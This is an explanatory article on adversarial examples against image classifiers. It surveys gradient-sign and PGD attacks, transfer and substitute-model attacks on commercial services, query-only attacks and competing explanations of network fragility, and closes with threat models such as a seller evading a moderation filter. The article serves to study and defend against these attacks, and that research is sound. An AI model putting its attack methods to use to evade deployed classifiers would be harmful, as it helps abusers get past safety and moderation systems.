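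In a neural network, the gradient varies as the image changes, so a single step is only an approximation. Even so, in 2014 a single step with ε = 0.25 made a neural network for all ten digits misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, another network misclassified 87% of the altered images. The best-known example is a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled a gibbon after each input was changed by about one brightness level.

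### Repeated steps

Taking many small steps and recalculating the gradient after each one deals with most of the approximation error. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD. If α is the size of a step, then

next image = project( current image + α · sign(gradient at the current image) ).

The projection returns any input value that exceeds the budget to the nearest permitted value. With a budget of ε = 8/255 and a step size of α = 2/255, five steps in the same direction would move an input value 10 levels from its starting point, and the projection would reduce that distance to 8. The fast gradient sign method amounts to a single step with α = ε.

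PGD can still get stuck at a point where every small step lowers the loss, even when a better adversarial example exists elsewhere within the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much this matters by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much better than PGD. The experiment supports this for the networks they tried, but it can't rule out rare perturbations with much higher losses that gradients don't lead to.

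How much repetition helps depends on the adversary's goal. Carlini and Wagner compared three L∞ attacks on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. For each image they looked for the smallest budget that worked, and counted the attack as a failure only if no budget worked. The table gives the success rate and the average budget of the successful attacks.

| Attack | Any wrong class | Random target | Least likely class |
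|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step | 100%, 0.004 | 2%, 0.064 | 0% |
| Repeated steps | 100%, 0.004 | 99%, 0.01 | 98%, 0.03 |
| Carlini and Wagner's search | 100%, 0.004 | 100%, 0.006 | 100%, 0.01 |

A single gradient step was enough to cause some error with a change of about one brightness level (0.004). It almost never produced a chosen class out of a thousand, even when larger changes were allowed, presumably because the original gradient is no longer accurate after a long step. Carlini and Wagner write that they could reach any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, which is a change of one level. Their own averages are a little higher, at about 1.5 levels for a random target and 2.5 for the least likely class, but few people would notice those changes either.

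### Transfer from one model to another

In a black-box attack, the adversary doesn't know the model's architecture or parameters and so can't calculate its gradient. The adversary can instead build the adversarial example on a different model and hope that it transfers to the target.

Szegedy and colleagues tested transfer by splitting the MNIST training digits into two halves of 30,000. They trained two networks with different architectures on the first half and a third network on the second half. The smallest perturbations that fooled one of the first two networks fooled the other 26% of the time, but fooled the third only 6% of the time, not much more than the 2% to 3% error rate caused by random noise of the same size. When they enlarged the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel, the rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise still caused errors less than 3% of the time. The smallest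 perturbation only just crosses the first model's boundary between classes, and another model's boundary may lie slightly further out, so an adversary who relies on transfer has to accept a larger change. Carlini and Wagner's margin κ also helps examples transfer by pushing them further past the first model's boundary.

Models that misclassify the same image tend to give it the same wrong label. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* compared a deep network with a simple linear classifier on adversarial examples built to fool the network. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 85% of the time.

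Adversarial examples also transfer between different kinds of model. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) built adversarial digits on a logistic classifier and tested them on other types of model. A support vector machine, which separates classes by the widest possible margin, misclassified 91% of them. A decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, misclassified 87%. The neural network was much harder to fool, and misclassified at most 38% of the examples from any source. A majority vote among five different models was still fooled by 44% of the examples from the logistic classifier. The budget in most of these tests was 0.25, which is fine for digits but would be conspicuous in a photograph.

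### Substitute models

According to *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an adversary who trains a model on separately collected data "relies somewhat on luck". If the target answers queries, the adversary can instead train a substitute to imitate it. Papernot and colleagues started with 100 digits and recorded the target's label for each. They trained a first substitute on these, used its gradients to make new images that would help locate the boundaries between classes, and had the target label those too. Each round doubled the collection, so after three rounds they had used 800 queries. They then used the fast gradient sign method to make adversarial examples against the substitute and passed these to the target.

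They attacked two digit classifiers that they had trained themselves, using commercial services from Amazon and Google that didn't reveal the model to the customer. After 800 queries, the Amazon classifier misclassified 96% of the adversarial digits and the Google classifier 89%. These rates are high partly because the task was easy. The budget on the Amazon test was 0.3, the images were simple, and the Amazon model turned out to be a logistic classifier, the kind that a gradient-sign step fools most efficiently.

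Recent studies find that attacks do transfer between models, but less reliably than many published rates suggest. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, point out that most earlier tests used substitutes and targets with the same training data and list of classes, which a real outsider may not have. They collected about 2 million images from the web, trained substitutes on subsets with 2 to 25 classes, and attacked standard ImageNet models. The drop in the targets' accuracy ranged from 21%, with a single two-class substitute, to 61%, with four substitutes of 14 classes each. When substitutes and targets shared both data and classes, the drop was 58% to 72%. For matching sets of architectures, using the substitutes with the most classes, sharing data and classes increased the drop by about 4 to 14 points. Earlier tests therefore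 exaggerated the threat, but an outsider with several decent substitutes could still greatly reduce a target's accuracy.

The strongest white-box attack may not transfer best. Repeated steps tend to fit the perturbation to peculiarities of the substitute, according to earlier work reviewed in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025). Attacking several substitutes at once improves transfer, as does randomly resizing and padding the image at each step, because the perturbation then has to work under more varied conditions. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that examples built on substitutes trained to resist attacks transferred significantly better than those built on standard models.

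Among Borji's heavily altered images, a second network kept the original label on about 97% of the digits, 36% of the CIFAR-10 images and 10% of the ImageNet photographs. The effect on realistic pictures is therefore largely specific to the model the images were made for.

### Attacks by query alone

An adversary can also use the target's answers to improve the image directly, without a substitute. Suppose the logistic classifier with 100 inputs returns its probability. The adversary raises one input by 0.2 and queries the classifier again. If the probability rises, say from 0.731 to 0.735, that input's weight is positive, and if it falls, the weight is negative. After 101 queries, one for the original image and one for each input, the adversary knows the sign of every weight and can take the same gradient-sign step as someone who has the parameters.

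For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the same procedure would take 150,529 queries to find one gradient, and it would have to be repeated after every step because a neural network's gradient changes. Practical methods therefore change many inputs at once and estimate the gradient from a sample of random directions, which is less accurate but needs far fewer queries.

If the target returns only a label, small changes to a picture usually leave the label the same. The adversary can instead start from a picture that already has the wrong label and blend it with the original. The adversary tests the halfway blend, then keeps halving the range in which the label changes. Ten queries locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the distance between the two pictures. The adversary then looks for nearby points on the boundary that are closer to the original.

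Queries can also improve a substitute. Jalwana and colleagues used repeated halving to find images near the target's boundaries and trained their two-class substitutes on the target's answers. With 10,000 such images per class, the attack improved by 5.1% over transfer alone. Simple blends of two photographs improved it by about 3.5% and used ten times as many images.

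## Why accuracy on ordinary data does not carry over to attacks

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) examined a neural network that classifies 94.78% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Attacks with an L∞ budget of 8/255 changed its output on every one of those images, so its robust accuracy is 0%. The attacks do not invalidate the ordinary test result. By Hoeffding's inequality, 10,000 test images put the network's ordinary risk at no more than about 6.4%, with 95% confidence, and that bound does not cover attacked images.

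The attacks measure a different quantity, the adversarial risk:

R_adv(f) = P(f(x + δ) ≠ y for at least one δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε), with (x, y) drawn from D.

This is one minus the robust accuracy, and it equals the ordinary risk R(f) when ε = 0. An adversary is free to leave an image alone, so R_adv(f) is never lower than R(f). Clean accuracy is therefore a ceiling on robust accuracy. An engineer would like it to be a floor as well, or at least to imply one, and the argument that it doesn't has four premises:

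1. Training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss on inputs from D small.
2. Testing estimates the average error on inputs from D.
3. An adversary replaces each input with the worst permitted input near it.
4. Most legitimate inputs have a misclassified input within the budget.

It follows that a classifier can do very well on the test and fail on nearly everything in an attack. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, write the contrast as two averages:

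ordinary loss = average over D of loss(x, y)

adversarial loss = average over D of the maximum of loss(x + δ, y) over all permitted δ.

The first three premises explain why the test gives no information about altered images. A camera almost never produces the exact pattern that an attack adds, so such images have practically no probability under D, and misclassifying them adds nothing to the training loss or the test error. Testing ten million photographs instead of ten thousand would reduce the uncertainty in the 5.22% error rate, but it would still check only one permitted variant of each photograph.

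A network is fragile only if some of its errors lie close to legitimate photographs. If all of them were far away, even the worst permitted image would be harmless, and robust accuracy would equal clean accuracy. Whether errors lie close by depends on the classifier. They do in standard image networks, but this is less true of networks trained to resist attacks, one of which has a robust accuracy of 71% in Salvatore and colleagues' comparison.

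Researchers have not agreed on why errors lie so close to ordinary inputs. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) treats adversarial examples as a systematic property of deep learning rather than a fault in individual networks, because they transfer between architectures and training sets. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists half a dozen proposed causes, including the shape of decision boundaries and layers that greatly magnify certain changes in their input, then investigates another.

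### Local linearity

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* proposed that networks behave almost linearly over short distances. If so, small input changes with the right signs add up much as they do in a linear classifier. A single gradient-sign step often causes an error, which would be odd if the gradient changed direction completely within the allowed perturbation. Earlier research reviewed in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) also found that decision boundaries curve only slightly near the data.

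Salvatore and colleagues object that linearity doesn't explain why repeated steps work so much better than one. If the loss were linear across the allowed range of perturbations, the first gradient would stay correct and further steps would add nothing. But in Carlini and Wagner's tests, one step almost never made the classifier output a randomly chosen class, while repeated steps nearly always did.

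A linear classifier can also be very hard to attack. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, gives an example using images that are all-black or all-white squares with a little pixel noise. Pixels run from −1 to +1, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can tell the squares apart even if an adversary changes every pixel by 0.9. Nakkiran trained a neural network, ResNet18, on 10,000 of these squares until it matched 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each pixel by 0.01 then flipped its output on almost every test image. The network had still been robust after one pass through the training data, so its vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels.

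Linearity therefore explains how small changes combine, but not why the boundary is close enough for them to cross it. Tanay and Griffin suggested in 2016 that the boundary "tilts" so that it lies close to the data in directions where the data hardly vary. Ordinary inputs differ little in those directions, so the tilt barely reduces accuracy on them.

### Useful features that a small change can reverse

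According to Ilyas and colleagues, a classifier has good reason to place its boundary so near the data. Take two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and let a feature g be any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The feature is useful if

average of y · g(x) > 0,

and it is robustly useful if this remains true after the worst permitted change:

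average of the minimum of y · g(x + δ) over all permitted δ > 0.

A non-robust feature helps a classifier label ordinary images correctly, but an adversary can make it indicate the wrong class.

Suppose a classifier receives two inputs, A and B, that are independent and normally distributed within each class. A has a standard deviation of 1 and averages 1 in class +1 and −1 in class −1. B has a standard deviation of 0.1 and averages 0.1 in class +1 and −0.1 in class −1. The sign of either input alone gives the right class 84% of the time. The most accurate rule weights each input by its class +1 average divided by its variance, so it uses the sign of A + 10B. An adversary can move each input by 0.2, which is a fifth of a standard deviation for A but two standard deviations for B.

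| Rule | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of A | 84% | 79% |
| Sign of B | 84% | 16% |
| Sign of A + 10B | 92% | 44% |

Ordinary training produces the 92% rule because it minimizes only the average error. B does help predict the class, and more data would only confirm this. The example also shows boundary tilting, since the line A + 10B = 0 passes close to the data in the direction of B, where the data vary least. The rule is also linear, so all three explanations describe it correctly.

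To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues picked a new class for each training image, altered the image slightly until a standard network assigned it that class, and relabelled it with that class. To a person, the altered photographs look mislabelled, such as a dog marked "cat". The researchers trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

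| Labels in the training set | CIFAR-10 | A reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| New class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| New class fixed for each old class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking because, if every dog in the training set carries the same wrong label, a network that relied on what people see would learn to mislabel every dog in the test set. The network must have learned the right answers from something in the perturbations.

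The theory would also explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, since networks trained on similar data tend to pick up the same fragile clues. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the set with fixed new classes. The better an architecture did on the ordinary test, the more often adversarial examples from the original network fooled a standard network of that architecture.

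They also tried the reverse, building a training set that kept mainly the features a robust network uses. For each photograph, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer responded as it had to the photograph. Ordinary training on these images produced some robustness, whereas training on images made the same way with a standard network produced almost none. The effect is small at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. When Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, ordinary training on the images made with the robust network gave a robust accuracy of 2.0% at that budget, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that these images still contain non-robust features.

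### Bugs as well as features

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several published replies to Ilyas and colleagues, Goh (2019) asked whether the perturbations might also contain faint traces of ordinary, robust features. He trained a linear model on the relabelled images using only features he could prove were robust. With random new classes, the model scored 23.5% on the ordinary test, so leakage accounts for part of that result, and perhaps for more than a linear model can detect. With fixed new classes it scored 6.8%, below chance. The fixed-class result is therefore better evidence for the theory, even though it looks the strangest.

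Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples contain nothing useful. He changed the attack so that each step pushed one network's prediction towards the target class and those of ten others, trained from different random starting points, towards the true class. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, his examples fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time. The rates for ordinary PGD examples were 99.6% and 52.1%. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed new classes, a network trained on PGD images classified 23.7% of the ordinary test images correctly, compared with 2.5% for one trained on his images.

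Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted this in *Discussion and Author Responses* and wrote that they had never meant to say that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They argued that fixing the bugs would leave the fragile features in place. That claim is weaker than the title of their original paper suggests, but the experiments support it. They also noted, reasonably, that examples that do not transfer between models, and from which a model learns nothing useful, strengthen the evidence for a link between transfer and features.

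Crawford and colleagues measured how often attacks alter features of the data and how often they exploit blind spots peculiar to one network. For each attacked network, they trained four more copies from different random starting points and checked whether the perturbation also changed the copies' average output. If it did, the attack had probably altered a feature; otherwise, it had exploited a blind spot. When perturbations were limited to a small size, a sizeable share of successful attacks used blind spots, but above a certain limit most used features. Adversarial training protected against the blind spots, and on CIFAR-10 an attack needed a perturbation of about 32/255 to alter the features that an adversarially trained network relied on.

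Blind spots are also easier to disrupt. Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to images attacked at a strength of 16/255. The classifier still assigned ordinary PGD examples to the adversary's chosen class 95% of the time, but it assigned examples designed not to transfer to their true class 86% of the time.

### High dimensions and small error regions

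In a space with many dimensions, even a small error region can be close to almost every point. Gilmer and colleagues developed this argument in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) for data spread evenly over a sphere. On a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, any one coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of 1/√d. When d is large, nearly all of the surface therefore lies close to the equator, whichever axis is used to define it.

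Suppose the classifier errs only on a polar cap that covers a fraction μ of the surface. The cap begins at a height of about z/√d, where z is the number of standard deviations that a bell curve exceeds with probability μ. A typical point is near the equator, so

typical distance to an error ≈ z/√d.

For an error rate of 5.22%, z is 1.62, and with d = 3,072 the distance is 0.029. Two random points on the sphere are usually about 1.41 apart. Cutting the error rate to one in a million only raises the distance to 0.086. A cap is also the most favourable shape for the designer because, by the isoperimetric inequality, no other region of the same area has less of the sphere within a given distance of it.

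If photographs were spread like this, high accuracy would give almost no protection, and a training method could change that only by removing almost every error. Researchers have since looked for similar results about actual networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) concerns networks with random parameters. These networks have learned nothing from data, so their adversarial examples cannot come from fragile but predictive features. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) belongs to the same line of theory.

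But photographs do not fill the space evenly. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the natural images of one class vary in only about 10 to 20 dimensions. With d = 20, the distance for a 5.22% error rate is 0.36, which is no longer small. This weakens the argument but doesn't show that images are safe, because an adversary doesn't have to stay among natural images. The argument would also apply to people, who misread about 1% of the German road signs, although nobody can run a white-box attack on a person to check. The strongest objection is that the number of inputs can't explain why networks with the same 3,072 inputs have robust accuracies ranging from 0% to more than 70%.

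### Features that share neurons

Another possible source of fragility is how a network stores information. Each layer represents an image as a list of numbers, one per neuron, and researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. A layer with n neurons can have at most n directions at right angles to one another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied small networks that store more than n features by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

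Overlap makes the features interfere. If feature i has direction v_i and is active to degree a_i, then a network that looks for feature j finds

a_j + sum over all other features i of a_i (v_i · v_j).

On ordinary images, few features are active at once, so their overlaps with any other feature add little to it. An adversary can slightly activate many features at once. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05, activating each by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the target, even though the target isn't in the image. In the 2022 experiments, vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed.

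Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested cause and effect in both directions using small networks trained to store 100 features in 20 neurons. Making the features rarer increased superposition and, apart from one dip, vulnerability. Training the networks against attacks reduced superposition, and the standard networks had about twice as much interference as the robust ones. Nobody can yet directly measure or control superposition in ResNet18, a full-sized image network, so they used a proxy, the error that a second network makes when it tries to break the layers' activity down into separate features. This error was lower for robust networks. In the last group of layers, PGD examples also activated 2.8 times as many of these features as clean images did. These results fit their theory, but they acknowledge that they can't tell how much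 of the vulnerability superposition causes in real networks.

Stevinson and colleagues used a task in which they could calculate the true class after any change to the input. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples, because any change that altered the output also altered the correct answer. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and PGD's perturbations closely matched the direction predicted from the overlaps (cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match).

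Stevinson and colleagues then narrowed the last layer of image networks. On CIFAR-10, they used the overlaps to predict how an attack would affect the classes that were neither its source nor its target. The predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual effects when the layer had two dimensions for ten classes, but only 0.16 when it had ten dimensions. The two-dimensional bottleneck also reduced clean accuracy from 89% to 59%. Strong weight decay, a common technique that keeps parameters small, improved the predictions without such a bottleneck. It reduced the number of dimensions in use from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

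### How much of image space a class occupies

Salvatore and colleagues started from the images that a network accepts as members of a class, including those that look like nothing to a person. They define the network's perceptual manifold for class c as every possible image to which it assigns that class with high confidence:

M(c) = all x between 0 and 1 with p(c | x) > 0.9.

No one can list all these images, so the researchers sampled them. Each sample started as random noise. They repeatedly adjusted it to raise the probability of c, keeping every input value between 0 and 1, and stopped when the probability passed 0.9.

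They then estimated how many dimensions the samples vary in. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances of the samples along perpendicular directions. The participation ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The first estimate of the dimension equals d if the variance is the same in all d directions, and 1 if only one direction has any variance. For example, variances of 4, 1 and 1 give (4 + 1 + 1)²/(4² + 1² + 1²) = 36/18 = 2. A second estimate compares the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, but it gives only a lower bound when the dimension is high.

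The researchers made the same measurements on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP has no fixed classes, so they counted an image as belonging to the class "a photo of a cat" if its similarity to that text was at least 0.6.

| Network | Input values | Participation ratio, network's manifold | Participation ratio, natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
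| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | about 10 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, full-sized images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

Nearest-neighbour estimates of dimension were at least 500 for the standard CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for natural images. Because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch between networks and people "exponential misalignment". The network classifies vast numbers of images as cats that no person would, and nearly all of the sampled images look like noise.

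The CLIP result suggests that training on fixed class labels isn't the cause. However, ordinary photographs typically reach a similarity of only about 0.3 to a simple description, so most real photographs of cats fall outside CLIP's "cat" manifold as defined here. A string of random letters also produced a manifold of about the same dimension as a real description did. The measurement may therefore reflect CLIP's responses to optimised noise more than its concept of a cat.

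### From dimension to distance

To connect dimension with attacks, Salvatore and colleagues modelled a manifold as a filled ellipsoid with k dimensions, placed at random among images with d input values. If r is the root mean square of its radii, the average squared distance from a random image is

(d − k)/6 + max(0, √(k/6) − r)².

The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. In each of these, the coordinates of the random image and the ellipsoid's centre are independent numbers between 0 and 1, and their squared difference averages 1/6. The second term is the remaining gap in the directions the ellipsoid covers. Each dimension added to the ellipsoid reduces the first term by 1/6.

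In simulations with d = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. The squared distance between two random images is 512. For the radii used in the simulations, the formula gives about 11 in the full-dimensional case, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of 7.1, but a budget of 8/255 allows a distance of at most 1.74. So the model explains why the manifold gets closer as its dimension increases, but not why an attack can reach it.

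The evidence for that step comes from 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% upwards. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional manifolds. The manifolds of the most robust networks had participation ratios of about 250, far above the 10 or so of natural images. The squared distance from random noise to the manifold was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional manifolds and fell towards zero for the highest-dimensional ones. Distances from real photographs followed the same pattern but were slightly shorter. In the network with 71% robust accuracy, samples from the three lowest-dimensional classes (80 to 140 dimensions) were recognisable as a deer, a dog and a horse. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

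This pattern is consistent, but it doesn't prove that high dimension causes the vulnerability, because Salvatore and colleagues compared existing networks without changing the dimension of any of them. Training against attacks could separately raise robust accuracy and lower the dimension. One network reached 43% robust accuracy with manifolds of about 1,400 to 3,000 dimensions, so a large gain in robustness doesn't require a dimension close to that of natural images.

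The method itself produces part of the correlation. Every sample begins as noise that varies equally in all 3,072 directions. If a tiny change reaches 90% confidence, the finished samples are still almost the same noise, so their participation ratio must be close to 3,072. (A million samples of pure noise would give about 3,063.) For fragile networks, a short distance and a high dimension are therefore nearly the same observation. The fixed threshold also complicates the comparison. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident on test images that they classify correctly, while standard ones are often at least 95% confident, so a 90% threshold includes most of what a standard network recognises but only the extreme cases for a robust one.

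Salvatore and colleagues also compare their result with AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. They call adversarial examples "a prototypical warmup problem of misalignment at the level of perception" and suggest that alignment may prove even harder. In both cases, people want good behaviour over an enormous range of inputs but can check only a few. The experiments cover only how networks classify images, so the comparison with intentions and values is an analogy.

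### Telling the explanations apart

Most of these accounts are compatible because they describe different things. Local linearity concerns how small changes add up, non-robust features concern which patterns in the data help predict the labels, superposition concerns how a network stores what it has learned, and the perceptual manifold describes the region of inputs that the network assigns to a class. A network could use non-robust features, store them in overlapping directions, respond almost linearly to small changes, and classify nearly any noise image as a cat after a slight adjustment. Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition would even explain the relabelling experiments, since a perturbation that works through interference contains traces of many useful features.

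Researchers also disagree about why features are fragile. Ilyas and colleagues attribute a feature's fragility to the pattern in the data. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on what overlaps with it. If fragility comes from the data, attacks should transfer between networks that learn the same features from the same kind of data. If it comes from the overlaps, attacks should transfer only when those networks also arrange their features alike. In Stevinson and colleagues' small networks, attacks transferred 5% of the time when the inputs were uncorrelated and each network had its own arrangement, and 98% of the time when correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on all of them. This supports the overlap explanation, at least in a task designed to have no fragile features. In photographs, correlated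 data would produce both similar features and similar arrangements, so transfer alone can't show which explanation is right.

Salvatore and colleagues think that non-robust features can't be the whole cause, because robust networks compress the entire manifold and don't just ignore certain features. But a network that stopped using thousands of non-robust features would also stop responding to changes in thousands of directions, which might itself shrink the manifold.

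Experiments that change one suspected cause at a time would be more informative. If dimension is the cause, a training method that shrinks the manifold without adversarial examples should raise robust accuracy. If superposition is the main cause, giving a full-sized network separate directions for its features should also raise it, even with the same training data. If the data are the main cause, neither change would help much as long as fragile clues still improved the average score.

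## What real adversaries want, know and can do

Even if a small change to any photograph could make a classifier mislabel it, an attack still requires someone who wants that error, can find it and can get the altered image to the model. A threat model describes this attacker's goal, knowledge, access and allowed changes, and the time and resources an attack uses. For example, the seller who wants to advertise a forbidden weapon needs the site to accept his advertisement, so any class other than "weapon" will do. He knows the site's rules but not the model's parameters, and he can access the model only through an upload form that returns "accepted" or "rejected". He can change the photograph as much as he likes, provided buyers can still see what he is selling. Each attempt takes a few minutes and may lose him an account.

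Small differences in these details matter. If the site also displayed a "weapon score" for each photograph, the seller could tell which rejected pictures came close and would need far fewer attempts. Researchers often leave these details vague. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) reviewed the 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Two of the papers assumed an adversary who knew everything about the model except its training data, but one called this setting "white-box" and the other called it "gray-box". Apruzzese and colleagues would prefer researchers to drop these terms and specify what the adversary knows about each part of the system, and whether "access" means reading it or changing it.

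### Five kinds of allowed change

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sorts attacks by what the adversary is allowed to do to the input. The table lists its five classes, each with a deployment where it might apply.

| Allowed change | Limit on the adversary | Possible deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Must alter a given input so slightly that people can't tell it from the original | A clerk alters a medical scan to change an automated diagnosis, and a doctor later views both versions |
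| Content-preserving perturbation | Must alter a given input but keep its content | A pirate streams a football match on a site that blocks copyrighted video |
| Non-suspicious input | May create any input that looks ordinary to people | A vandal designs a roadside poster that cars read as a speed limit |
| Content-constrained input | May create any input that still does its job | A spammer writes a message that has to sell something |
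| Unconstrained input | None | A thief shows pictures to the camera of a stolen phone that unlocks by face |

An L∞ budget of 8/255 roughly represents the first class, imperceptible changes, which is the hardest to match to a convincing deployment. If a clerk alters a scan and the doctor has the original, a computer can compare the two files and detect a change of a single brightness level. If nobody has the original, the change can be visible as long as it looks unremarkable. Gilmer and colleagues found no realistic scenario that required imperceptible changes, and found that a simpler attack would work in many scenarios.

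Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) reached the same conclusion in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* after examining the security of a large company's deployed systems. They argue that most relevant adversaries can't make tiny changes to a model's inputs and don't have to keep their changes tiny. The small-perturbation rule therefore gives the adversary both too much power and too little. The vandal with the poster can't set individual pixels in a car's camera, whereas the spammer can rewrite the whole message. A proof that no change within 8/255 alters the output doesn't protect against either of them.

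Defenders of the rule reply that it is a minimum test of reliability and was never meant to imitate real attackers. Part of this reply is simple logic. Let B(x) be all the images within the budget around x, and let A(x) be all the inputs that a particular adversary could submit in place of x. If A(x) contains all of B(x), then

robust accuracy over A ≤ robust accuracy over B.

A classifier that fails the small test will therefore fail against this stronger adversary. Passing the test gives no information about how the classifier handles the rest of A(x). The inequality doesn't apply to the vandal, who can't produce most of the images in B(x), so the test is only indirect evidence about his attacks. A model whose output flips after a change nobody can see has probably not learned what people mean by a stop sign, but that doesn't show that a printed poster could exploit the fault.

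Researchers use a similar argument to justify white-box tests. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) studied detectors that look for intruders in network traffic. They call white-box access "highly unrealistic" because outsiders can neither inspect nor query such a detector, but they grant it anyway, reasoning that a model that withstands white-box attacks should do even better in practice. Across about 2,200 configurations, networks with fewer layers were harder to fool on average. But the simulated adversary used only three gradient methods, so the result may not apply to an intruder who disguises traffic in some other way.

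### The case that attackers guess

Apruzzese and colleagues recall that several industry participants at a 2022 seminar on machine-learning security remarked that "real attackers guess". The researchers, who include staff at Meta and Norton, then looked for evidence of anyone outside a laboratory using gradients to fool a classifier. They searched a public database of more than 1,600 AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". These low counts are weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because victims can't report an evasion they don't notice.

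They also obtained records from a security company whose image classifiers look for phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the system analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and flagged 9,174 as uncertain, for people to check. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that might be adversarial examples. Most of the others were unlike the training data, for instance because a company had a new logo. The most common tricks in the 100 were restyled company names, blurred logos and cropping. None of these requires calculating a classifier's gradient, and phishers have used similar tricks against text-reading software for decades.

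Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain, because a picture doesn't show whether its maker calculated the changes or guessed them. Their conclusion is also less secure because the sample contains only pages that the detector was uncertain about. A page that it classified as legitimate with high confidence would never have reached the queue, and Carlini and Wagner's attack can be set to produce such confident errors. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) states the slogan more carefully, saying that Apruzzese and colleagues were unable to identify an attacker who computes gradients. They also concede on their conference poster that "maybe real attackers do compute gradients", though nobody can yet prove it.

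### What an attack costs

The better argument for the slogan is that an adversary will normally choose the cheapest method that works, and blurring a logo costs very little. The head of AI at Sophos, a security company, has said that calculating an adversarial example is less expensive than building a tool that produces many varied attacks without an obvious common feature by which defenders could recognise them all.

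Suppose the seller earns $50 from each forbidden advertisement that gets through. Relighting and cropping a photograph costs $1 of his time and works 5% of the time, so he makes an average of $1.50 per attempt. A tool that uses gradients would cost $5,000 to build and then work 60% of the time, also at $1 per attempt, for an average of $29. After N attempts, the tool is the better choice if

29N − 5,000 > 1.5N,

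which is true from the 182nd attempt. A man with one gun to sell will guess, but a gang with thousands of advertisements might build the tool. The balance also shifts if the site blocks the simple tricks, or if someone publishes the model and makes the tool cheaper to build. So even if Apruzzese and colleagues were right about attackers in 2022, that needn't remain true.

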